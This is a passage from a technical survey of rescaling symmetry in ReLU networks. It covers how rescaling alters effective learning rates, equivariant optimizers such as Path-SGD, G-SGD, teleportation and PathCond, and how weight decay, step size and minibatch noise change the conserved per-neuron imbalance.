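$$d_i\theta_i-\frac{\eta}{d_i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta)=d_i\left(\theta_i-\frac{\eta}{d_i^2}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta)\right).$$

The bracket is a gradient step on the original network with learning rate $\eta/d_i^2$ for weight $i$. The factor $d_i$ in front does not affect the function, so the two networks still compute the same thing after the step. The same argument applies to every later step, so gradient descent on the rescaled network is equivalent to gradient descent on the original with these per-weight learning rates. Momentum does not change this, because a running sum of gradients scales in the same way as the gradients.

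Because the factor is squared, rescaling a neuron by 10 makes the effective learning rate 100 times smaller for its incoming weights and 100 times larger for its outgoing weights, a 10,000-fold difference. If the factors are known, training each weight with learning rate $\eta d_i^2$ undoes the effect. This takes one learning rate per weight matrix when a whole layer is rescaled by a single factor, but if every neuron has its own factor, the learning rates must also differ within each matrix.

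### Fine-tuning one neuron from slope 1 to slope 2

The one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a line of slope 1 for positive $x$, at both $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Suppose we fine-tune both copies to slope 2, using the single example $x=1$ with right answer 2 and half the squared error as the loss:

$$L=\tfrac12(aw-2)^2.$$

Write $e=aw-2$ for the error, which starts at $-1$. The gradient is $ea$ for the incoming weight and $ew$ for the outgoing weight. With very small steps, the slope $aw$ changes at the rate

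$$\frac{d(aw)}{dt}=-e\,(a^2+w^2).$$

The error is the same for both copies, but $a^2+w^2$ is 2 for the balanced one and 100.01 for the unbalanced one, so the unbalanced copy starts learning about 50 times faster. For a fixed product $aw$, the sum $a^2+w^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal, so no network on the curve starts learning more slowly than the balanced one.

Whether the extra speed helps depends on the step size, as the slopes after one step show:

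| Step size | From $(1,\,1)$ | From $(10,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

With step 0.1, the balanced network's slope rises steadily and passes 1.99 after eleven steps. The unbalanced network's slope overshoots to 11.01, then swings to about $-71$. On the third step its incoming weight drops to about $-49$, which switches the neuron off at $x=1$. The gradient is then zero, so the output stays at 0 permanently. With step 0.01, the unbalanced network almost exactly reaches the target in one step, while the balanced one takes about 130 steps to pass 1.99.

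For small steps, one update multiplies the error by about $1-\eta(a^2+w^2)$. The error shrinks only if this number lies between $-1$ and 1, which requires

$$\eta<\frac{2}{a^2+w^2}.$$

At the starting weights, this stability limit is 1 for the balanced network and 0.02 for the unbalanced one. The balanced network's limit falls to 0.5 by the time the network reaches slope 2, because both of its weights have grown to 1.41. An unbalanced network therefore has a different range of usable step sizes, but it is not always slower to train.

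Imbalance harms training in a real network because many neurons share one step size. If half the neurons have weights like $(1,1)$ and half have weights like $(10,\,0.1)$, a step size small enough to keep the second half from diverging trains the first half very slowly.

One remedy is to push the network towards balance during training. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, adds a penalty to the loss, the average over neurons of

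$$\big(\log\lVert w_i\rVert-\log\lVert a_i\rVert\big)^2,$$

which is zero when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. In a small test, with 20 hidden neurons fitting a noisy curve, plain gradient descent became unstable at step size 0.02 and the penalized version did not. But the penalized network's validation error at that step size was 0.568, worse than the 0.521 of the unstable baseline. A weaker penalty, tested at a single step size, made almost no difference to validation error. The test supports the link between balance and stability, but it doesn't show that the penalty produces a better network.

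### Adam narrows the gap

On its first step, Adam moves every weight by $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$, the balanced network goes to $(1.1,\,1.1)$, with slope 1.21, and the unbalanced one goes to $(10.1,\,0.2)$, with slope 2.02. The slope changed by 0.21 in the balanced network and by 1.02 in the unbalanced one, about 5 times as much. With gradient descent, the ratio was about 50.

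Rescaling a weight by $d_i$ divides both Adam's average gradient and the square root in its denominator by $d_i$, so their ratio doesn't change. A change of $\eta$ in the rescaled weight corresponds to a change of $\eta/d_i$ in the original. Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator, Adam on a rescaled network is therefore Adam on the original with learning rate $\eta/d_i$, whereas gradient descent would have $\eta/d_i^2$. So Adam reduces the effect of rescaling but doesn't remove it. For a neuron rescaled by 10, the incoming and outgoing learning rates differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

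### Imbalance also decides how fast a neuron changes direction

With a single input, a neuron can change only its slope. With several inputs, its incoming weights also have a direction, which determines the pattern of inputs the neuron responds to. Let $r=\lVert w\rVert$ be the length of the incoming weight vector and $s=w/r$ its direction. The neuron contributes $q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x)$ with $q=ar$. Wang writes gradient flow in terms of $q$ and $s$:

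$$\dot q=-(a^2+r^2)\,B,\qquad \dot s=-\frac{a}{r}\,T,$$

where $B$ and $T$ depend only on the network's function and the data. All the influence of rescaling sits in the two factors in front.

The first factor, $a^2+r^2$, is the same as in the slope example. The second, $a/r$, depends on whether the neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are larger. For example, neurons with $(r,a)=(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both have $a^2+r^2=100.01$, so their contributions grow equally fast. But $a/r$ is 0.01 for the first and 100 for the second, so the second neuron, which has the larger outgoing weights, turns 10,000 times faster.

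Wang studies how imbalance, measured by $D=|a^2-r^2|$, affects one ReLU neuron learning to imitate another with Gaussian inputs. When $D$ is large, increasing it speeds up the neuron's alignment with its target if the outgoing weight is larger (the time is proportional to $1/D$), but slows it down if the incoming weights are larger (the time is proportional to $D$).

Rescaling can determine which neuron learns what. Wang starts eight neurons with the same direction and equal contributions, and trains them to imitate a single target neuron. If all eight have the same scale, they all learn the target and contribute equally. If one has a large outgoing weight and the other seven have large incoming weights, only the first turns towards the target, and the contributions of the other seven shrink to zero. The first neuron fits the target so quickly that little error remains to turn the others.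 The two networks compute the same function as each other both before and after training.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases, a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target and a large enough imbalance. Another experiment used two target neurons and network neurons that started in different directions. Moving the large outgoing weights from one pair of neurons to another changed which pair learned the targets for all 20 random seeds at every imbalance tested. The switch failed in some runs when both neurons with large outgoing weights began nearer the same target, so the starting direction matters as well as the scale.

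### Path-SGD

Neyshabur and his co-authors motivated Path-SGD, their rescaling-equivariant training method, with an example of two equivalent networks that compute very different functions after a single gradient descent update. The slopes 1.21 and 11.01 above are another example of this effect.

Their route was to change the notion of distance. A gradient descent step can be written as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the current weights $\theta_t$:

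$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\theta+\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2.$$

Neyshabur and colleagues replaced the last term with the distance between path vectors. The path vector $\pi(\theta)$ has one entry for every route from an input to an output, equal to the product of the weights along that route. Rescaling doesn't change these products because its factors cancel along every route.

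Minimizing the new expression exactly is too hard, so Path-SGD solves for each weight separately while holding the others fixed. The version in their experiments is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\frac{\eta}{\gamma_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i},\qquad \gamma_i=\sum_{\text{paths through }i}\;\prod_{j\neq i}\theta_j^2,$$

where the product runs over the other weights on the path. The proof of equivariance takes one line. Scaling a weight by $d$ divides $\gamma_i$ by $d^2$ and the gradient by $d$, so the step becomes $d^2/d=d$ times as large, in proportion to the weight. (The printed proof leaves out the factor $1/d$ on the gradient, but the theorem is correct.)

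In the one-neuron network, $\gamma$ is $a^2$ for the incoming weight and $w^2$ for the outgoing one. With step size 0.1, Path-SGD takes $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,\,1.1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ to $(11,\,0.11)$, and both updated networks have slope 1.21.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but one forward and one backward pass give every $\gamma_i$, adding about as much computation as one extra training example per batch.

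Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on four image datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each network started either from ordinary balanced random weights or from a rescaled version of them. For the rescaled version, they drew 2,000 hidden neurons at random, with repeats allowed, and rescaled each by 10 times a random number from a log-normal distribution. SGD and AdaGrad (an optimizer that, like Adam, adapts the step for each weight) did much worse on the rescaled networks, often with errors too large to fit on the plots. The Path-SGD curves were identical for the two starts.

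Path-SGD often learned faster than the other optimizers from balanced starts too. Its final test error without dropout was sometimes considerably lower than theirs, though SGD was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. Equivariance guarantees that Path-SGD's results match between the two starts, but it does not by itself imply these gains over the other optimizers. The gains are an empirical finding on fully connected networks of one shape.

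### G-SGD

Another way to get equivariance is to train the path products themselves. There are far more paths than weights, but most of the products are redundant. Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights $w_1,w_2$ and outgoing weights $w_3,w_4$. Its four path products satisfy

$$w_2w_4=\frac{(w_1w_4)(w_2w_3)}{w_1w_3},$$

so three of them determine the fourth. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, prove that a network with $m$ weights and $H$ hidden neurons needs only $m-H$ of these products, which they call basis paths. The other $H$ dimensions are the ones rescaling removes.

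G-SGD first computes ordinary gradients, then converts them into gradients for the basis paths by inverting the chain rule. It takes a gradient step on the path products and translates the result back into weights, holding one weight per hidden neuron fixed. In the one-neuron network, the only path product is the slope $aw$. The loss gradient with respect to this slope is $-1$ for both copies, so a step size of 0.1 raises both slopes from 1 to 1.1.

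Meng and colleagues tested the method on 34-layer image classifiers with and without residual connections. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Data | SGD | G-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual connections | CIFAR-10 | 7.76 | 7.00 |
| Without residual connections | CIFAR-100 | 36.41 | 30.74 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 7.13 | 6.66 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 27.74 |

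The gains are larger without residual connections, as expected if rescaling is the cause, because the residual version of G-SGD handles rescaling only inside each block. In a separate test on networks with two hidden layers, the advantage over SGD shrank as the layers got wider and $H$ became a smaller fraction of $m$. G-SGD also beat Path-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when training started from balanced initial weights.

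G-SGD is equivariant under rescaling but not, in general, under permutation. Meng and colleagues choose the basis paths by position, for example by singling out the weight that joins neuron 5 in one layer to neuron 5 in the next. Reordering one of the layers puts a different weight in that position, so the update changes. Path-SGD sums over all paths and is equivariant under both rescaling and permutation.

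### Teleportation

Teleportation keeps the usual optimizer and moves the weights instead. Before a training step, it jumps to another point on the orbit where the gradient is larger:

$$\theta'=g\theta,\qquad g=\arg\max_{g}\lVert\nabla L(g\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The jump leaves the loss unchanged. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) explains its benefit with a standard inequality. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $\beta$ and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, one gradient step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. A larger gradient therefore raises this guaranteed minimum drop, at least for the next step.

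This argument has a problem under pure rescaling. In the one-neuron network, $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2=e^2(a^2+w^2)$, which grows without limit along the hyperbola, so no point on it has the largest gradient. The curvature also grows with $a^2+w^2$. If the step size shrinks to $1/(a^2+w^2)$ to compensate, the guaranteed drop in loss is about $e^2/2$ everywhere on the curve, so jumping does not increase it. Teleportation can still help by matching the weights better to a step size that is already fixed.

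*Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023) proves that SGD with a teleportation before every step reaches a region where the gradient is small at every point on the orbit, whereas ordinary SGD guarantees a small gradient only at the current weights. The theorem assumes that curvature is bounded and that the largest gradient on the orbit exists, which holds, for instance, when the set of transformations is closed and bounded.

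The paper also connects teleportation to Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian $H$. At the point with the largest gradient among all weights with the same loss, the gradient satisfies $H\nabla L=\lambda\nabla L$ for some number $\lambda$. The Newton direction $H^{-1}\nabla L$ is then the gradient divided by $\lambda$, so a plain gradient step has the same direction as a Newton step. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, points out that the scale factor remains unknown. The argument also assumes that teleportation can reach any point with the same loss, but rescaling reaches only a small subset of those points.

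In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a larger family of transformations that allows any invertible matrix between layers. These transformations preserve the loss only on the batch used to compute the teleportation. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and teleported once, during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Teleporting made training converge faster with AdaGrad, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, and took less time than one epoch.

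The method has rarely been tested at scale. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) counts only a handful of earlier studies, including one on small networks of about three layers. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) attributes the earlier algorithm's heavy computation to two matrix inversions per update, and tests a replacement on larger image datasets, time series and a small language dataset. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests training a model to predict where to jump, which might make the method practical for large networks.

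### PathCond

PathCond, introduced in *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026), also moves the weights along the orbit, but only once, before training starts. The aim is to find the equivalent network for which gradient descent behaves most like descent on the path products, rather than one with a large gradient.

They start from the path-lifting $\Phi(\theta)$, which is the path vector of Path-SGD with extra entries for paths that begin at a bias. For a neuron $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ it has two entries, $\Phi=(aw,\,ab)$. While the neuron is active, its output is $aw\,x+ab$, which is linear in $\Phi$. In deep networks too, the output for a given input is a weighted sum of entries of $\Phi$, and the pattern of active neurons determines which entries are included. As long as that pattern stays the same, the loss is a function $\ell(\Phi)$ of the path-lifting.

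If the weights follow gradient flow, the chain rule gives

$$\dot\Phi=-P_\theta\,\nabla\ell(\Phi),\qquad P_\theta=\partial\Phi(\theta)\,\partial\Phi(\theta)^{\top},$$

where $\partial\Phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\Phi$ with respect to the weights. The matrix $P_\theta$ is the path kernel. Rescaling changes neither $\Phi$ nor $\nabla\ell$, so all of its effect on training goes through $P_\theta$. In the one-neuron network without a bias, $\Phi=aw$ and $P_\theta=a^2+w^2$. The two learning speeds in the fine-tuning example, 2 and 100.01, are path kernels.

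With a bias the kernel is a $2\times2$ matrix, and rescaling can distort its shape as well as its size:

$$P_\theta=\begin{pmatrix}a^2+w^2 & wb\\ wb & a^2+b^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(a,w,b)=(1,1,1)$ the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Rescaling by 10 moves the parameters to $(0.1,\,10,\,10)$, where the eigenvalues are 200.01 and 0.01. The network now changes its slope and intercept in the same direction 20,001 times as readily as in opposite directions, so no single step size works well for both.

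Ideally $P_\theta$ would be the identity matrix, because gradient descent on the weights would then follow gradient descent on $\Phi$. PathCond looks for the rescaling that brings $P_\theta$ closest to the identity, up to an overall factor $\alpha$, since the learning rate can absorb a common scale. It measures closeness with the log-determinant divergence

$$\operatorname{tr}(X)-\log\det(X)-p,$$

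which is zero only when the $p\times p$ matrix $X$ is the identity.

Nobody could store $P_\theta$ for a real network. It has one row per path, and ResNet-18 has about $10^{53}$ paths. But $P_\theta=\partial\Phi\,\partial\Phi^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G=\partial\Phi^\top\partial\Phi$, which has one row per weight. After some algebra only the diagonal of $G$ remains, and its entries are the numbers $\gamma_i$ from Path-SGD, with bias paths included. The final criterion is equivalent to choosing the factors $d_i$ that minimize

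$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of }\gamma_i/d_i^2}{\text{geometric mean of }\gamma_i/d_i^2}.$$

This ratio is 1 when all the values are equal and larger otherwise. PathCond therefore evens out the $\gamma_i$ as far as rescaling allows. If it could make them all equal, a plain gradient step would also be a Path-SGD step with one overall learning rate.

The algebra assumes that $G$ has no zero eigenvalues, though Lebeurrier and colleagues acknowledge that in general it has some. It always has some when there are hidden ReLU neurons with nonzero weights, because $\Phi$ stays constant along the rescaling orbit, so each of these neurons contributes a direction in which $\partial\Phi$ is zero. The formula is therefore a geometrically motivated heuristic. For the neuron with a bias, starting from $(1,1,1)$, it gives a factor of 0.84, which lowers the ratio of the eigenvalues from 3 to 2. A smaller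 factor would bring the ratio closer to 1.

The algorithm has three parts:

1. Compute every $\gamma_i$ with one backward pass through the network.
2. Go through the hidden neurons one at a time. With the others fixed, the best factor for a neuron is the positive solution of a quadratic equation.
3. Repeat the sweep, ten times in the experiments, and apply the resulting factors to the weights.

The amount of computation in a sweep is proportional to the number of weights. The whole procedure took between 22% and 103% of the time of one training epoch. Ten sweeps achieved nearly all of the possible improvement in the criterion for a small fully connected network, but only 20 to 30% of it for a convolutional network and ResNet-18.

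PathCond rescales the one-neuron network $(10,\,0.1)$ by a factor of 0.1, which gives $(1,1)$, the point on the hyperbola with the smallest gradient. PathCond and teleportation therefore move the network in opposite directions along this curve. The next table compares the slope after one training step of size 0.1.

| Method | From $(1,1)$ | From $(10,\,0.1)$ | What rescaling the starting weights changes |
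|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.21 | 11.01 | Learning rates, by $1/d_i^2$ |
| Adam | 1.21 | 2.02 | Learning rates, by $1/d_i$ |
| Path-SGD | 1.21 | 1.21 | Nothing, at any step |
| G-SGD | 1.10 | 1.10 | Nothing, at any step |
| PathCond, then gradient descent | 1.21 | 1.21 | Nothing, if the sweeps converge |
| Teleportation by rescaling | – | – | No largest gradient exists |

Path-SGD and G-SGD make every update equivariant to rescaling. PathCond instead maps all equivalent starting points to the same representative before ordinary gradient descent begins. Rescaling the network halfway through training would therefore affect gradient descent after PathCond but not Path-SGD.

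Lebeurrier and colleagues tested PathCond on fully connected networks with 2 to 8 hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD at learning rate 0.001. Networks that began with PathCond reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs, with the largest gain at three hidden layers. Equinormalization, an older method that rescales after every step to minimize the total squared size of the weights, gave no speed-up.

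These networks used batch normalization after every hidden layer, which cancels changes in the size of a neuron's incoming weights, so the rescaled starting points may not have computed the same functions as the originals. The second test avoided this problem in the hidden layers by using a convolutional network with batch normalization only after the last layer. PathCond reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for both the plain network and Equinormalization, and came close to its final training accuracy about 20 epochs earlier.

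The advantage shrinks as the learning rate grows, and at the largest rates tested PathCond did about as well as the baseline. Lebeurrier and colleagues attribute this to instabilities that outweigh the effect of initialization. Another possible explanation is that rescaling changes the effective learning rates, so some of the gain at 0.001 may come from larger steps in a network that was otherwise training too slowly. A baseline with a tuned learning rate for each layer would separate the two explanations.

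PathCond changes the weights most when layers differ in width. With a common form of random initialization, the average $\gamma_i$ for weights entering a layer of $n$ neurons is about $n_{\text{out}}/n$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. In the CIFAR-10 networks this is 0.02 for the hidden layers and 1 for the output layer, a 50-fold spread. When all layers have the same width, the values are already nearly equal, so PathCond barely changes the weights. Experiments on MNIST autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, fit this explanation, since PathCond helped more as the middle layers became narrower than the outer ones.

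PathCond also sped up training with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which rescaling only approximately preserves the function. Rescaling changed the output by about 10% in shallow networks and 0.1% in the deepest. So the speed-up depends only on starting with weights of suitable sizes, even if rescaling changes the function somewhat.

All of these experiments used SGD. Lebeurrier and colleagues leave Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer that updates whole weight matrices, to future work. A rescaling that suits SGD may not suit Adam, because the path kernel describes gradient descent, where rescaling changes learning rates by a factor of $1/d_i^2$, while under Adam the factor is $1/d_i$.

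## Which of the equivalent rescaled networks training arrives at

Rescaled copies of a network learn at different speeds and usually finish training at different weights. If the training steps are infinitely small, the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant, so the starting weights determine which of the equivalent networks training reaches. Weight decay, large steps and minibatch noise all change this difference, and in the simplest networks they shrink it.

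### The conserved imbalance

Let $w$ hold a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and let $a$ hold its outgoing weights. The loss is the same at $(cw,\,a/c)$ for every $c>0$, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c=1$ this gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_wL-a\cdot\nabla_aL=0.$$

Gradient flow changes $w$ at the rate $-\nabla_wL$ and $a$ at the rate $-\nabla_aL$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2\big)=-2\big(w\cdot\nabla_wL-a\cdot\nabla_aL\big)=0.$$

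Gradient flow preserves each ReLU neuron's imbalance $\Delta$, defined as the squared length of its incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron of a fully connected network, at any depth and for any differentiable loss. Summing over a layer shows that the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring weight matrices is also constant, and they proved this layer version for convolutional networks too.

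In the one-neuron network, $\Delta=w^2-a^2$ is 0 at $(1,1)$ and 99.99 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Fine-tuning to slope 2 ends at the only point with positive weights where $aw=2$ and $\Delta$ has its starting value. The balanced copy ends at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ and the unbalanced one at $(10.00,\,0.20)$. Both compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but the unbalanced copy changed almost entirely by doubling its outgoing weight.

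On a plot of $w$ against $a$, the rescaling orbits are the hyperbolas $wa=\text{constant}$ and the paths of gradient flow are the hyperbolas $w^2-a^2=\text{constant}$. The two families cross at right angles because the gradient has no component along an orbit. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) compares the conservation of $w^2-a^2$ to Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws in physics from continuous symmetries. Permutation is a discrete symmetry, so it gives no such law.

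Rescaling a neuron by $c$ changes its imbalance to $c^2\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2/c^2$, which increases from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ as $c$ goes from $0$ to $\infty$. In a network with one hidden layer, each orbit therefore contains exactly one network with any given list of imbalances, provided no neuron has all-zero weights on either side. Gradient flow keeps the imbalances constant, so their starting values determine which network in the orbit training reaches.

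Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed in 2023 how to count the independent quantities that are conserved for every dataset. Such a quantity must stay constant when the weights move along any gradient that some dataset could produce. It must also stay constant along any new direction reached by alternating between two gradients, much as a driver shifts a car sideways by alternating between steering and reversing. The number of independent conserved quantities is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions reachable in these ways. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the count is one per hidden neuron, so the imbalances are the complete list.

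### Growth makes an old imbalance small

The law fixes the difference between the squared incoming and outgoing sizes, so their ratio can still change. Du and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs on 1,000 examples, using gradient descent with small steps. The table gives the squared size of the network's three weight matrices. The starting values follow from the variances of the random initial weights.

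| Start | Squared sizes at the start | Squared sizes after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 42.90, 43.76, 43.68 |
| Unbalanced | 10, 1, 0.1 | 55.50, 45.65, 45.46 |

In the unbalanced run, the first matrix's squared size was ten times the second's at the start and 1.2 times at the end. The difference between the squared sizes changed only from about 9 to 9.85. For the balanced run, the paper reports differences of no more than 0.14, which does not match its printed sizes, but even the larger gap of 0.86 that those sizes give is small compared with 43. Networks that start small and grow a lot therefore end up nearly balanced, even without anything pushing them towards balance.

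Weights that barely grow during training keep the imbalance they started with. For example, the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons could be initialized by drawing each weight with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its layer, a common choice for ReLU networks. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the squared length is then about 2 for the incoming weights and 0.005 for the outgoing weights. The incoming weights are about 20 times as long as the outgoing ones, purely because of the widths of the layers.

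### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the term $-\lambda\theta$ to gradient flow, where $\lambda$ is its strength. This shrinks both squared lengths at the rate $2\lambda$, so

$$\Delta(t)=e^{-2\lambda t}\,\Delta(0).$$

Weight decay shrinks each neuron's imbalance exponentially towards zero, whatever the data. It leads to balance because the balanced network has the smallest total squared weight among the equivalent rescaled networks. With $\lambda=0.01$, fine-tuning from $(1,1)$ and from $(10,\,0.1)$ ends at the same weights, about $(1.41,\,1.41)$.

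The process can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, one of the settings in Kunin and colleagues' experiments, the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve. That is 89 epochs with their 100,000 images and batches of 256, and their runs lasted 100 epochs. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 shortens the halving time to less than two epochs.

Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and tracked the difference between the squared sizes of channels in two neighbouring convolutional layers. With strong weight decay, this difference fell exponentially, as predicted. With weaker decay it moved in complicated ways, but a formula that also accounts for the finite step size matched the measurements almost perfectly. The formula uses gradient sizes measured during training, so it explains the drift afterwards but doesn't predict it from the starting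 weights.

### Large steps

For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel as they do in gradient flow, but the squares of the gradients remain:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta^2\big(\lVert\nabla_wL\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla_aL\rVert^2\big).$$

In the one-neuron network at $x=1$, with error $e=aw-2$, the gradients are $ea$ and $ew$. The law becomes

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2e^2)\,\Delta_t,$$

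which *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives for the same two-weight model. Each step shrinks the imbalance as long as $0<\eta|e|<\sqrt2$.

Small steps change the imbalance only slightly. Starting from $(10,\,0.1)$ with step size 0.01, it falls from 99.99 to 99.98 and then stays there, because the error is almost gone after one step. The drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, and the same stretch of training takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total drift is roughly proportional to $\eta$. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, studies the layer version of the law in deep ReLU networks and finds that the drift scales as $\eta$ to a power of about 1 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

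Step sizes above the stability limit, which is 0.02 at $(10,\,0.1)$, have a much larger effect. With a step size of 0.025, the error changes sign at every step and grows in size, from $-1$ to $1.5$, $-2.3$, $3.4$ and eventually $-16.6$. These large errors quickly shrink the imbalance until the step size is stable. The error then dies out, and training ends at about $(7.15,\,0.28)$ with an imbalance of 51.

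So large steps reduce the imbalance only until training becomes stable. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, show that any stable endpoint of the one-neuron model with target slope $y$ satisfies

$$|\Delta|\le2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2}-y^2}.$$

For step size 0.025 and slope 2, the bound on the imbalance is 79.9. The paper's three runs ended with an imbalance exactly at the bound. The run above ended well below the bound because its error had grown so large before it died out.

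Real networks often train in this oscillating regime. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that gradient descent tends to raise the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, to around $2/\eta$. The loss then goes up and down from step to step while still falling over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves for two variants of gradient descent that the weights jump back and forth across the valley of minima while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. For the one-neuron network, the sharpness at a minimum is $w^2+a^2$, so lower sharpness means better balance. The proof covers only smooth losses, with occasional tiny random disturbances to the weights. The drift also need not stay within one rescaling orbit, so in a larger network the function can change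 along the way.

Larger networks don't always move towards balance. At a balanced neuron with one output, the parts of the two gradients that lengthen or shorten the weights are equal in size. But the gradient of the incoming weights can also have a part perpendicular to those weights, which turns the neuron towards different inputs. A finite perpendicular step makes the weight vector slightly longer, so the incoming weights grow and the neuron becomes unbalanced. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found drifts in both directions when they trained ReLU networks with three hidden neurons on 24 examples. Their formula for the drift is exact only until the oscillation switches a neuron on or off, which happened within ten steps.

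### Minibatch noise

The loss on every batch of examples has the same rescaling symmetry, so every batch gradient satisfies the equation at the start of this section. As Kunin and colleagues point out, random differences between batches therefore do not affect the imbalance in the limit of infinitely small steps. With finite steps, they affect it through the squared gradients. This effect can persist at a minimum, unlike the error in full-batch training, because the batch gradients average to zero there but need not be zero individually.

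Rescaling a weight divides its gradient by the same factor, and this determines the direction of the push. The imbalance falls when the incoming weights are too large, because their gradients are then too small, and rises when the outgoing weights are too large. With the network's other weights fixed, the push is zero at exactly one point on the neuron's orbit, where the squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights are equal on average. Their sum is also smallest there, so minibatch noise moves a neuron in the opposite direction from teleportation, which is used to reach points with large gradients.

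Equal gradients imply equal weights in the one-neuron network, but not in general. Suppose each training step on that network uses a single example at $x=1$, whose target is 2 plus random noise with standard deviation 1. Starting from weights $(10,\,0.1)$ with step size 0.01, the imbalance halves in roughly 4,400 steps and keeps falling towards zero. Ziyin and colleagues (2023), surveyed by Zhao and colleagues, derived the distribution of weights that SGD settles into for losses with this symmetry and proved that it favours balanced solutions. The push towards balance vanishes when a network fits every training example perfectly, because the gradient of every batch is then zero.

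The next table compares how each process changes the unbalanced copy. Adam is close to a rule that moves both weights by the same amount at every step. Such a rule conserves $w-a$ instead of $w^2-a^2$, so it makes the imbalance slightly larger.

| Training process | Final weights from $(10,\,0.1)$ | Final imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $(10.00,\,0.20)$ | 99.99 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.01 | $(10.00,\,0.20)$ | 99.98 |
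| Gradient descent, step 0.025 | $(7.15,\,0.28)$ | 51 |
| Equal steps for both weights | $(10.10,\,0.20)$ | 102 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay 0.01 | $(1.41,\,1.41)$ | 0 |
| Single noisy examples, step 0.01 | Drift towards $(1.41,\,1.41)$ | Halves in about 4,400 steps |

Momentum also breaks the conservation law. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved in *Keep the Momentum* (2024) that no conservation law remains for ReLU networks trained with momentum. Kunin and colleagues describe the imbalance under momentum as a damped spring driven by the gradients. At the usual settings, the imbalance behaves much as it does without momentum, except that training speed changes.

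### Rich and lazy learning

The imbalance also affects how a network learns. In lazy learning, the hidden neurons barely change, and the network fits the data by recombining its initial features. In rich learning, the neurons' input weights change direction, so the neurons come to respond to different inputs.

Which of these happens depends on the two factors in Wang's equations, $a^2+r^2$ for the speed at which a neuron's contribution $q=ar$ changes and $a/r$ for the speed at which it turns. As before, $r$ is the length of the incoming weights, and $a$ is a positive outgoing weight. Dividing the second factor by the first gives

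$$\frac{a/r}{a^2+r^2}=\frac1q\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+r^2}.$$

How much a neuron turns while its contribution changes depends on the size of that contribution and on the share of the neuron's squared weight that is on the outgoing side. Learning is lazy when the contribution is large, because a small relative change in the weights can then fit the data. For a given contribution, large incoming weights also make learning lazy.

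| Incoming length $r$ | Outgoing weight $a$ | Contribution $q$ | Turning relative to growth |
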